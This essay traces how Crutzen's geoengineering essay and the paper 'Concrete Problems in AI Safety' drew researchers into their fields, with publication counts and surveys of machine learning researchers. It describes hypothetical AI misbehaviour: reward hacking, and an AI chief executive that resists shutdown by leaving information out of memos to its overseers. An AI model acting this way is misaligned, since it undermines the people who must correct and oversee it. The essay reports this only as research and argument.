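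A taboo can keep researchers away from work they privately think is sensible. As long as they all keep quiet, each will overestimate how many colleagues disapprove. A prominent scientist can then change behaviour quickly, without changing many minds, by showing that someone can take the subject seriously and stay respected.

Some scientists tried to stop the essay's publication. Connor (2006) reported that they feared it would encourage people to treat the symptoms of climate change rather than its causes. Ralph Cicerone, then president of the US National Academy of Sciences, wrote in the same issue as the essay that the opposition had continued even after peer review and revisions, for reasons that were sincere but "not wholly scientific", though he did not name the objectors. In Eco-Business' *Geoengineering*, the journalist Eli Kintisch says that the essay was published only because Cicerone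 intervened. It appeared with six critical commentaries.

Objectors probably would not have gone to such trouble over an unknown author. Fahy quotes the journal's editor, Stephen Schneider: "the messenger was the message".

### Papers and authors before and after 2006

Oldham, Szerszynski and colleagues (2014), in *Mapping the landscape of climate engineering*, searched a large database of scientific publications and checked the results by hand. They found 16 publications on solar geoengineering from 1990 to 2007, or fewer than one a year. There were 15 in 2008 alone, and 49 in 2013, when a journal's special issue raised the total. The timing of the rise from 2007 to 2008 fits with scientists having read the essay, run a climate model and written up the results. The rise was also much steeper than the growth of topics after a scientific prize, although the number of papers on a topic can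 easily multiply when it starts at one a year.

Belter and Seidel (2013), in *A bibliometric analysis of climate engineering research*, found the same surge with a different search. They identified 750 articles from 1988 to 2011 on all kinds of climate engineering, including removing carbon dioxide from the air. About 56% had appeared since 2008, and articles on solar geoengineering had increased exceptionally fast between 2006 and 2009. But about 30% of all the articles were editorials, reviews, news items and similar pieces, compared with 8% to 15% in related fields, so some of the growth came from people discussing whether to do research.

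Climate engineering as a whole is less convincing evidence of Crutzen's influence. Oldham and colleagues counted 72 publications in 2008, up from 21 the year before, but most of the increase was in work on removing carbon dioxide, which Crutzen had mentioned only in passing. The size of the jump also depends on the search terms. Belter and Seidel found 114 publications from 2004 to 2007, mostly on oceans, soils and farming, that Oldham and colleagues had not included. Belter and Seidel's counts also show no dip before the surge.

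Neither team counted new authors year by year, but a rough estimate is possible. Oldham and colleagues found 401 people who had published on solar geoengineering up to 2013. The 16 publications before 2008 would account for only 64 of them, even if each had four authors and nobody appeared twice. Most of the others must have entered the field after Crutzen's essay. Some were senior scientists who had moved from other subjects. The junior ones usually worked with senior colleagues, so in many cases Crutzen may have influenced the supervisor, who then influenced the student.

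*Different Takes* includes accounts by two scientists who were young at the time. Ben Kravitz started as a graduate student in 2007 and in a couple of days read everything published on geoengineering. He remembers Crutzen fondly but doesn't say he chose the subject because of Crutzen's essay. Govindasamy Bala had begun modelling geoengineering with Ken Caldeira in 1999, when, he says, even talking about it was taboo. Caldeira joked that their paper would be either forgotten or celebrated in the distant future. The essay brought Bala recognition for work he had already done, and he believes that Crutzen's sentence about the taboo changed the field abruptly.

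The essay also drew in critics of the idea, so it evidently made the topic respectable without persuading everyone who studied it to favour the technology. Robock (2016), in *Albedo enhancement by stratospheric sulfur injections: More research needed*, says that work Crutzen inspired had shown serious risks, including ozone loss and changes in regional rainfall. Robock was among the first to publish on the subject after the essay, and in one of his most influential papers he argued against injecting sulphur over the Arctic or the tropics.

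### Other reasons for the growth

The most common rival explanation is that governments had failed to cut emissions. Parson (2021), in *The US National Academies on Solar Geoengineering Research and Governance*, says this was largely why solar geoengineering became prominent. The New Republic's *Here Come The Weather-makers* likewise attributes scientists' new openness to their alarm at global warming and at how little most countries were doing about it. Crutzen gave the same reason for writing, so his influence is hard to separate from the effect of the policy failure itself. But emissions had been rising steadily for decades, which does not easily explain why papers multiplied between 2006 and 2008. More likely, failed policy made many scientists willing to consider the idea, and Crutzen made it easier for them to say so.

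Möller's stronger objection is that interest was already growing in 2003 and 2004, when the US National Research Council, the British Tyndall Centre and the US Defense Department organised workshops and reports. She thinks these activities probably mattered at least as much as the essay, and that Crutzen's fame makes him a convenient figurehead for a change with many causes. *Workshop Report on Managing Solar Radiation* (Lane, Caldeira and colleagues, 2007) describes a meeting that NASA and the Carnegie Institution held in November 2006, only three months after the essay appeared. Planning for it may well have begun before then. However, Fahy cites a 2007 news report in which scientists at such meetings said they had decided to explore the subject because of Crutzen's article.

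Shared computer experiments came too late to explain the first surge. Kravitz and others proposed a standard set in 2011, which grew into the Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project, where research groups run the same scenarios on different climate models and compare the output. A student whose department had a climate model could now begin with a defined task and be sure that other groups would want the student's results. The experiments probably helped sustain the growth, and they were the kind of work Crutzen had asked for.

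Special grants can't account for much of the early growth either. Oldham and colleagues found that the main funders up to 2013 were ordinary public agencies such as the US National Science Foundation, and that there had been little research directed specifically at climate engineering. They had funding information for only about a third of the publications, so the evidence is not conclusive, but it suggests that scientists took up the subject before dedicated funding arrived.

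### New money and a campaign against the field

Money became a much more plausible explanation in the 2020s. The Degrees Initiative, a charity that supports researchers in developing countries, has funded teams since 2018 and reports that new teams keep joining. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Who Funds and Who Pays* (2026) estimates that spending on solar geoengineering rose from under $6 million in 2020 to over $60 million in 2025. The foundation, which is critical of the technology, knew the value of fewer than half the payments it found and thinks the true amounts are at least three to four times higher.

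Much of the new money comes from a few large programmes. Solar Geoengineering Updates' *Solar Geoengineering in 2024* reports that Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced $75 million for research on cooling the planet, including outdoor experiments. The Simons Foundation in the United States promised $50 million over five years. A private company, Stardust, raised $60 million in October 2025 and planned to start releasing particles from aircraft in 2026, according to the campaign group Geoengineering Monitor's *Geoengineering the stratosphere*. Students entering the field today may not have heard of Crutzen.

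Outdoor work has remained much harder than computer modelling. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* says that the vast majority of research still uses models and calls outdoor experiments a "flash point". In 2021 Harvard researchers had to give up a balloon flight in Sweden after the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in the region, objected. The university ended the project in 2024. That same year, the city council of Alameda, California, stopped a test that sprayed sea salt from an old aircraft carrier. Crutzen had recommended starting with models and then running small atmospheric tests. Two decades later, scientists can model solar geoengineering with little risk to their reputations, but those who want to test it outdoors still face the older disapproval.

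Some academics want to bring back broader restraint. In January 2022 a group that included the political scientist Frank Biermann of Utrecht University called for an international non-use agreement, and hundreds of others have since signed. Governments that joined would agree not to fund the technology's development, allow outdoor experiments, grant patents or deploy it. The signatories make the moral hazard argument that kept scientists away before 2006, but they make it openly and want states to enforce the restraint. Funding has risen since they began, though they may still have discouraged some students or universities, particularly from outdoor work.

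### Why encouragement is easier to detect

Crutzen's influence is easier to see than Smalley's, partly because publication counts miss people who stay out of a field. A chemist who considered assemblers in 2002 but chose catalysts is counted only as a catalyst specialist, so the history of nanotechnology can't show whether Smalley drove anyone away. It does show that an eminent scientist's ridicule can coincide with a topic's obscurity when the topic already lacked experiments, money and a first problem for students.

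Climate engineering allows something closer to a comparison, because Edward Teller, the physicist known as the father of the hydrogen bomb, had promoted a similar scheme in 1997. In June 2006, before Crutzen's essay came out, the climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2006) noted that nobody had taken Teller's version very seriously, in part because he was estranged from other scientists. It predicted that Crutzen's would fare better because climate scientists respected him more. This prediction, made without hindsight, was right. The cases also differ in other ways, since the world had emitted nine more years of greenhouse gases by 2006 and Crutzen presented the idea as a regrettable last resort. But scientists could have taken up the idea from Teller if the proposal alone had been enough.

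Crutzen's proposal also required much less of researchers than Drexler's did. A climate scientist could try it by changing a few settings in an existing model and go back to other work if the results were dull. A chemistry student would have had no assembler to experiment on, even if Smalley had endorsed the idea.

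## "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the recasting of AI risk as machine learning

Crutzen's essay made it acceptable for climate scientists to study a disreputable subject and gave them an easy first experiment. In AI, these came separately. In January 2015, many of the field's best-known people signed a letter supporting research on AI's risks. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", published in June 2016 by six researchers with far less standing than Crutzen, listed problems to start on.

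### Mars and the open letter

Andrew Ng was one of the most prominent researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns from data. He taught at Stanford, had co-founded the online education company Coursera and was chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu. Jezebel's *The case against killer robots* (February 2015) quotes him as saying that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Ng accepted that either might become a serious problem in hundreds of years, but said "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He repeated the comparison in March 2016 and, according to Fortune (2016), added that he didn't mind others starting committees on the subject but did not want to be on one.

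A student who heard this could still believe in the danger, but would also learn that Ng, a leading figure, found it faintly comic. Anyone who chose it as a thesis topic risked seeming not to understand how limited AI was. Yet Ng also said he did not know how to work on the problem productively, so a workable experiment would have answered much of his objection.

The open letter had the opposite implication for a student's reputation. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, organised it. CSER, a Cambridge University centre that studies existential risk, lists some of the first signatories in its announcement, *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). They included Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley; Tom Dietterich, president of the field's main scientific society; Peter Norvig of Google; and all three founders of the AI company DeepMind.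 Nearly 7,000 people had signed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) by the time *AI Magazine* printed it, and the Future of Life Institute now lists 11,251 signatures.

A student could point to these signatories to show a doubtful supervisor that the subject was respectable. But the letter's wording was mild enough for almost anyone to sign. It called for research on reaping AI's benefits while avoiding "potential pitfalls", which people could support without believing in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Signing also didn't commit anyone to hiring a student who worked on the pitfalls.

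Ariel Conn of the Future of Life Institute watched four White House symposia on AI in the summer of 2016. In *Transcript* (Conn, 2016), she recalls that researchers often insisted on discussing only short-term issues, then brought up control and transparency as soon as they described their own work. Some newcomers found the arguments about AI's effects hard to make sense of. In *Truth in the ‘Killer Robots’ Angle?* (2017), Rahtz, who had become interested in AI two years earlier, describes "a persistent sense of unease" and calls the attempt to understand the situation somewhat overwhelming.

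### Accidents instead of superintelligence

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) proposed a way to work on AI safety without taking a side on superintelligence. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. John Schulman was at the research company OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley. Amodei had been in the field for only a couple of years, so the paper's authority probably came more from these institutions than from the researchers' reputations.

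*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* focused on accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour resulting from the poor design of real AI systems. It cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as an example of the extreme scenarios that dominated public discussion, and said researchers could discuss accidents productively without them. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Google's announcement of the paper, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative".

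The paper explains its five problems through an imaginary office-cleaning robot and suggests experiments for each.

| Problem | What the robot might do | A first experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest route | Have a simulated agent move a block past vases that nobody has told it to avoid |
| Reward hacking | Close its eyes because it earns rewards for seeing no mess | Let an agent distort its own perception, and see whether it still pursues the real goal |
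| Scalable oversight | Throw away something valuable because it can't ask about every object | Train an agent on a video game while rarely showing it the true score |
| Safe exploration | Push a wet mop into an electrical socket to see what happens | Build simulated worlds with dangers that a clever agent could predict |
| Distributional shift | Use harsh factory chemicals in an office | Build a speech recogniser that can tell when noise or an accent makes it unreliable |

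The treatment of side effects shows how a vague worry can become a thesis topic, because each proposed fix has a specific flaw that a student could work on. An obvious fix for the broken vase is to reduce the robot's reward according to *d*(*sᵢ*, *s*₀), the distance between the room's present state, *sᵢ*, and its initial state, *s*₀. The robot would then avoid breaking the vase, but it would also try to stop people from moving the furniture, because any change would reduce its reward. A better version compares the room with how it would have looked if the robot had followed some passive policy, π_null, such as standing still. But standing still is dangerous if the robot is already holding a heavy box. The designer must also choose a measure of distance, and some measures would treat a spinning fan as constant change.

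"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" classed some existing work as safety research. Safe exploration and distributional shift already had sizeable literatures, so a specialist in either could work on safety without changing projects. Researchers had studied side effects and reward hacking much less.

In a conversation that Conn introduced, Amodei told Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks, that Bostrom's scenarios could be seen as the same five problems in a system more powerful than people. The paper therefore changed the framing but left the underlying worry largely intact, and the change pleased sceptics. Oren Etzioni, a prominent critic of long-term fears about AI, said that these were "the right people asking the right questions". Amodei thought that Etzioni had earlier objected largely to vagueness, and that the new paper posed problems on which "you can actually sit down and write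 a paper". He also said that since he had joined OpenAI that summer, a number of people, some of them new to machine learning, had told him they wanted to work on these topics. Amodei was describing the reception of his own paper, however, and people who say they are interested may never start.

### How much the paper changed

Later writers adopted the vocabulary of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit it with turning philosophers' fears into a technical agenda. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a Google DeepMind report, used its problems to describe safety risks eight years later. Schulman and Steinhardt also helped write a successor, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, which broadened the field to include monitoring and effects on society. But researchers may cite a famous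 paper only as a courtesy, and a citation is weak evidence of why they chose their topic.

Machine learning researchers were also meeting about these issues before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" could have influenced them. Its bibliography includes a talk from a 2015 symposium called Algorithms Among Us and a contribution to a 2016 workshop on reliable machine learning, both held at major conferences.

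The older publication counts are consistent with the paper having been influential but can't show that it was. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) found that safety publications had grown increasingly fast since 2016 and that words such as "robust", "control" and "explore" were prominent in them, as one would expect if researchers had taken up the five problems. It assumes that the spread of deep learning caused part of the growth. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that publication sped up after 2015 in every AI subfield it examined, so the rise in safety papers at about that time could have happened without "Concrete Problems".

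Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences from 2020 to 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, while accepted papers of all kinds rose from 6,946 to 20,160. If safety had kept its 2020 share, there would have been about 99 safety papers in 2025, so growth in accepted papers overall accounts for only about 65 of the 1,248 extra safety papers.

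It is hard to credit the 2016 paper with the later growth. Safety's share was only 0.5% in 2020, four years after the paper appeared, and 1.5% in 2023. It then rose to 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025, by which time chatbots were in wide use and several famous researchers had warned of catastrophe. The 2020 figure is low partly because Silva put the robustness of narrow systems, such as image classifiers, in a separate category, which would have included much of the early work on distributional shift.

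The most popular topics also don't match the original list very well. Of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva's count, 761 were on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model. Amodei and colleagues mentioned it only briefly, among related problems they did not develop. Another 422 papers were on red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and 398 were on training models to behave as intended. The 127 on adversarial robustness and 113 on scalable oversight were closer to the 2016 agenda. The training papers also draw partly on that agenda, which suggested teaching a model to predict human judgements and using those predictions as rewards. This later became a common way to train chatbots.

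In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) found more work on robustness in a collection of 3,555 safety and ethics papers that includes preprints and work from before 2020. Among the 95% that barely engaged with the other field, about 20% dealt with robustness and 10% with learning or modelling rewards.

The growth of language models better explains much of the recent shift. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counted 100 papers from 2025 on mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the specific computations behind a model's behaviour. That was 3.7 times the earlier figure, and the study attributes the demand for this research to the use of large models in medicine, law and other high-stakes work.

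A sharper test would compare how many researchers started working on side effects and reward hacking, the problems the paper did most to define, with how many started on topics it only listed, such as privacy and transparency. Until someone does this, the evidence supports at most the claim that the paper gave a small field its common language and first exercises. The large influx of researchers came later, and most of them worked on other problems.

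### Respectable problems and safetywashing

A framing that makes a subject acceptable can also draw people to its least important parts. A supervisor will readily approve a project on noisy speech because it improves speech recognition, but companies would probably have paid for that work anyway for the same reason. Amodei and colleagues presented this overlap between safety and usefulness as an advantage, predicting that anticipating safety problems would help the field build more useful systems. For someone mainly worried about catastrophe, the overlap is a drawback, because an extra researcher adds least where industry already has a reason to solve the problem.

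Silva's counts partly support this criticism. Only 28 of the safety papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about controlling untrustworthy AI, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risks. This count understates the effort because it omits workshops, preprints and company reports, where much of the newest safety research appears. Work on interpretability or oversight may also reduce catastrophic risk without mentioning it in the abstract. Silva draws a different conclusion, that the field neglects people being harmed now as well as the disasters it cites to justify itself, because only 11% of the same papers mention any harm to people or social groups.

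Critics also accuse researchers and companies of safetywashing, or presenting gains in general capability as progress in safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether dozens of chat models' scores on common safety benchmarks, or standard tests, rose with the models' general capability and the computing power used to train them. The correlation was high for many of the benchmarks. A company could therefore improve its safety score by building a bigger model, and a student could publish a "safety" result that ordinary progress would soon have delivered, even if neither meant to deceive anyone.

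The improvement can be real even when the correlation is high, since a model that makes fewer mistakes may be safer to use. Ren and colleagues focus on progress that improves safety more than it improves everything else. They also caution that a benchmark with a low correlation is not necessarily good.

The criticism fits some of the five problems better than others. Ordinary progress may well make speech recognisers better with unfamiliar accents. But Amodei and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more common as agents became more complex, so a student who chose that problem in 2016 was working on something that greater capability could make worse.

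Some people wanted researchers to tackle the extreme scenarios directly. Amodei replied that science advances by testing. A researcher who can see which part of a predicted problem actually occurs can revise the idea and try again, which is impossible with a system that does not exist. Students also have practical reasons to start with a modest problem, since a doctorate requires publishable results and they can gain skills and a reputation before moving to a more important problem. Amodei expected researchers to move on in this way, leaving a topic once it became crowded. Baum doubted this, having seen too many researchers crowd into whatever was popular.

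Nobody has answered well whether newcomers do move on. Myers's finding that established scientists rarely leave familiar topics is discouraging. The publication data are ambiguous. In Roytburg and Miller's collection of safety and ethics papers, 78% of the 20,690 authors appear only once, but some had only just arrived, and others had presumably tried the subject and left. The reply is most convincing for students who arrive already worried about catastrophe and treat the first project as training. Students who chose the problem because it was publishable have less reason to leave it for one that is not.

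### How safety and ethics came apart

Amodei illustrated distributional shift for Baum with the example of Google's photo software, which had labelled Black people as gorillas. He blamed this partly on training data that contained too few people with darker skin. Many researchers would now class this failure under AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) examines a definition of safety research that would include AI ethics, because it covers any project that aims to reduce harm from AI. In practice, people usually treat safety and ethics as separate fields, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed fairness as a related topic outside its scope.

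In December 2025 Roytburg and Miller published the first large measurement of the split. They searched for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms in 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. A language model then removed irrelevant papers, leaving 6,442. They called a paper "pure safety" if it matched only safety terms (2,874 papers), "pure ethics" if it matched only ethics terms (2,959), and mixed if it matched both (609). They labelled authors in the same way, and mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

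The paper's main result is that 83.1% of collaborations linked authors in the same category. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure is higher than both, presumably because it also counts links between two authors in the mixed category, which made up 51% of the network. It therefore can't mean that more than 80% of collaborations took place strictly within safety or within ethics, although the paper's summary implies this.

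The method also produces some of the separation. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors by their papers, and coauthors share papers, so they will often get the same label even if neither avoids the other field. Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with versions in which they shuffled the labels at random. Shuffling removes this built-in similarity, so the real network's higher score does not show how much of the 83.1% reflects a social divide. The terms also came partly from surveys organised around the five problems of 2016, so Amodei and colleagues had helped to define the boundary that the study measures.

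The evidence that links between the fields depend on a few people is weaker still. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, but the figure was 86.4% when the labels were shuffled. Roytburg and Miller also report that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other within five steps, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers and 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. At that distance, ethics researchers were slightly better connected to safety researchers than to one another.

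The papers' texts also provide evidence of a divide. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to analyse the full text of nearly all the papers in their collection, and checked some of its results by hand. They found that 75% of ethics papers never referred to safety research and 60% of safety papers never referred to ethics research. Only 59 papers seriously tried to join the two fields' problems, and 32 attacked the other side's approach. Most papers in any specialty ignore neighbouring specialties, so these figures would be more informative if compared with those for a similar pair of fields. The two fields had many topics in common, including how to explain a model's decisions and how to teach it human values.

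Safety and ethics researchers also publish in different places. In Silva's data, 97% of safety papers appeared at general conferences on machine learning and language processing, compared with 66% of ethics papers. Recasting AI risk as machine learning seems to have worked in this respect, because a student can now publish on safety at conferences that future employers in the field already follow. The two communities also differ in training, funding and methods, and none of these studies can isolate the effect of framing.

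Silva examines framing most closely in papers on race. Several of these papers found that filters for toxic language, or training meant to make models behave well, harmed minority users, especially speakers of African American English. These are faults in safety measures, but the researchers presented and published the work as ethics. Only three of the 254 papers focused on race described the harm in safety terms.

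## What machine learning researchers and students say moves them

Conference papers show which problems researchers chose, but not what persuaded them. In February and early March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI and whether they would work on its dangers. Gates supported AI safety research and wanted to know how people outside the field would respond to the arguments for it.

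Gates chose 92 of the interviewees from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The other five were recommended experts. Most interviewees were early in their careers, with a median age of about 30, and 38 were doctoral students. People who agree to discuss the future of AI with a stranger for 40 to 60 minutes may be more open to unfamiliar ideas than colleagues who ignore the invitation, so the results probably overstate slightly how persuasive the arguments are.

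### An hour of argument

Gates put two arguments to the researchers. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates asked them to imagine an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Engineers find it hard to express such goals mathematically, so the AI might pursue something slightly different from what they meant.

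The second argument was that such a system would have an incentive to stop people from switching it off. It would have this incentive even without a survival instinct, because almost any goal is harder to reach once the system is off. In Gates's example, the AI chief executive needs people to approve its plans based on a one-page memo, and it leaves out information that might make them refuse. AI safety researchers call this idea instrumental convergence, meaning that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on.

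Each argument persuaded 55 of the 97 people at some point in the conversation, but many of them wavered. At least 18 called the first argument valid at one moment and invalid at another. Common objections were that developers would test their systems and add safeguards, that nobody would give a system such a badly designed goal, and that humans have alignment problems too.

About 76% of the researchers had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, and junior researchers were less likely than senior ones to know the term "alignment". The open letter of 2015 and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had both used the terms safety or robustness, which may be why more researchers had heard of AI safety. In early 2022, most young machine learning researchers could still have learned something new from a public statement about alignment.

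Gates asked some of the researchers whether they would work on alignment, and 55 answered. Three already did, and 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. Those who declined said they had other priorities and skills, were not at the forefront of such research, or would want to see examples of the problem in current systems. Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments, to spare them frustration, so the interested share of the whole group was probably lower than 13 in 55.

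Accepting the first argument that advanced AI would be dangerous made surprisingly little difference to whether people would work on alignment. Fifty people gave a view on both. Of the 37 who accepted the argument, 25 (68%) said they would not work on alignment, as did 9 of the 13 (69%) who rejected it. Thirteen is a small number, and the sceptics Gates chose to ask may have been unusually friendly.

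Expectations about the pace of AI seemed to matter more. Nobody who thought AI with the full range of human abilities would never arrive was interested in alignment, and the three people already working on it all expected such AI within 50 years.

### Who changed their work

At the end of July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers two yes-or-no questions about the interview's effects, and 82 replied. Forty-two of them (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to take new action in their work.

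Gates did not ask which way people's beliefs had moved, so the 51% who reported a lasting effect may have moved in either direction. Of the 47 people who had accepted the first argument, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the other 35. Some of those 35 may have accepted the argument later, and others may have become more confident that it was wrong.

The 15% is an upper limit on how many people changed what they were working on, because a "new action" could mean anything from starting a project to reading a paper or mentioning safety in a lecture, and the replies don't show which. Thirteen people had told Gates that they were interested in working on alignment. Eleven of them answered the follow-up, and none reported doing anything new. If they had acted as often as the people who had said no, about three of them would have. With numbers this small the difference may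 be a fluke, but it doesn't support the idea that people who express interest go on to act.

The interviews also had no comparison group. AI advanced quickly in the months after them, so some researchers might have changed their minds anyway. Someone who has just spent an hour talking may also be inclined to say the conversation was worthwhile.

An hour of private discussion, in which the speaker can answer each objection, should persuade a larger share of listeners than a speech. Similar conversations changed the minds of several biologists who had hoped to build mirror cells. If at most 15% of Gates's interviewees changed anything about their work, a much smaller share of a lecture audience would probably do so, although a lecture can reach thousands of people. However, Gates was not an eminent machine learning researcher, and the same arguments might have had more effect coming from one.

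The early interviews also included a question about how people came to work on their topics. Gates dropped it from the standard list after 22 people responded, so the largest set of interviews with machine learning researchers about AI risk contains little on how they chose their problems.

### Wanting more safety research and doing it

The research group AI Impacts has repeatedly asked authors at the leading conferences whether society should prioritise AI safety research more or less than it does now. The share who said more was 49% in 2016, 69% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. In the 2022 survey, early-career researchers tended to be somewhat more worried about AI than senior ones.

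Most of the growth that Silva found in safety's share of conference papers came after 2023, when support had already levelled off. If these opinions determined what people worked on, safety research should have grown most between 2016 and 2022. The lag before publication explains part of the delay but hardly all of it.

Researchers give up nothing by saying in a survey that society should do more, but switching to safety means giving up expertise, half-finished papers and perhaps a supervisor's goodwill. A specialist in computer vision might also want more safety research but think their own skills are better used elsewhere, just as a heart surgeon might want more cancer research. Of the 41 Gates interviewees who said how they would like their colleagues' attitudes to AI to change, 18 wanted colleagues to care more about ethics or safety. A smaller share of those asked were interested in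 doing alignment research themselves.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found the same mixture of concern and distance. P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Field wrote nine statements based on objections raised in 42 of Gates's interviews, and sent a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS. Of these, 111 people (about 10%) responded.

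Of Field's respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. 42% thought artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists, was too far away to be worth worrying about. Many respondents apparently thought researchers had a professional duty to be concerned about catastrophe, but didn't feel much concern themselves.

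Most respondents did not know the field's terms well. While 47% said they knew the alignment problem well or fairly well, only 21% said the same of instrumental convergence, and 63% had either never heard of it or knew only the name. Respondents who knew more of the terms worried more. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs", compared with 41% of the rest.

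Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. If so, clear explanations from respected figures could recruit many people. But the causation could easily run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. About 9% of the sample were safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship that funded the survey. They knew the terms and were also the most worried group, so including them would produce a correlation even if familiarity had no effect on anyone else's views. The correlation is weak in any case. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

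People can also understand an idea without knowing the term for it. Most respondents did not recognise the term "instrumental convergence", but about half (51%) agreed with a very similar idea, that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

### Does it matter who is speaking?

In two small studies, researchers read texts by different people and gave their reactions. Gates and Collin Burns, who also supported safety research, ran a pilot with 28 randomly selected authors from three machine learning conferences. Participants rated seven introductions to AI risk on seven-point scales for how much they liked, agreed with and learned from each one.

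The researchers' favourite was a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". A recorded talk by Gates about the interviews and a piece by Samuel Bowman, a specialist in language models, came next. John Schulman, who also co-wrote "Concrete Problems", and Stuart Russell followed. Researchers tended to dislike the introductions by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, who both worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy. In their comments, the researchers asked to hear from AI researchers and to see more experimental evidence, and they objected to philosophical arguments, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

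Gates and Burns concluded that the safety movement needed more material written by and for machine learning researchers. Readers' preference for Steinhardt may show that young researchers listen to people with standing in their own field, but it could also come from his style or content, because the texts differed in author, style and content at once. Steinhardt is a machine learning researcher who writes in an engineer's style. Most of his series is about how AI systems change as they grow, and it says little about human extinction, so sceptics had less to reject. Carlsmith is a philosopher who argues step by step for the possibility of a catastrophe.

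The ranking does not follow eminence very closely either. Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, was much better known than Steinhardt or Gates but scored lower than both. Gates's good score is hard to interpret because participants knew that Gates was running the survey and would pay them, although they seemed willing to criticise the talk.

One reader of the results proposed a better test that would keep the texts the same and swap the names. Half of the researchers would read Carlsmith's essay under his own name and half under the name of a leading machine learning researcher, and a second essay would be treated the same way. Any difference between the two groups that read the same essay would then be due to the name. Gates thought there was unlikely to be enough money or access to researchers to do this. The pilot also measured only how much people liked and agreed with each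 text, and people can like a text precisely because they don't have to do anything in response.

Field came closer to testing persuasion by randomly assigning texts and asking readers for their opinions before and after. One group read an excerpt by Russell on the dangers of misaligned AI. Another read part of Bill Joy's essay on dangerous technologies, the one that had alarmed Smalley in 2000. A third read a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and the fourth read an ordinary news article about AI that did not mention existential risk.

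Russell's excerpt received the highest ratings for plausibility. Opinions shifted slightly towards greater concern overall, but none of the texts changed them by a statistically significant amount. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. It is reasonable to conclude that a few minutes with an eminent researcher's argument do not transform the views of people who already work in AI, though Russell's words may still have some influence. The experiment measured beliefs straight after the reading, and nobody checked whether anyone's research changed later.

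### What academics worry about

*Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) suggests why agreement so seldom leads to action. Hobbhahn, a young researcher, tried to interest colleagues in AI safety while studying for a master's degree and then a doctorate in Tübingen, Germany. The account draws on between 100 and 200 conversations, mostly with doctoral students, ranging from brief chats beside a poster to long discussions. It is an advocate's testimony and includes no record of who said what, but much of it is unflattering to the advocate's own cause.

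People were more open to the subject than Hobbhahn had expected, but they disliked alarm. Those who first heard about human extinction were less likely to take the problem seriously, and some suspected that the speaker just wanted attention. Those who first heard about a technical difficulty, such as not being able to see inside a neural network's reasoning, were more likely to be interested. Hobbhahn therefore stopped mentioning extinction unless someone asked about it. The researchers in the text-rating pilot had similar preferences, but both groups were self-selected and consisted largely of the same kind of person.

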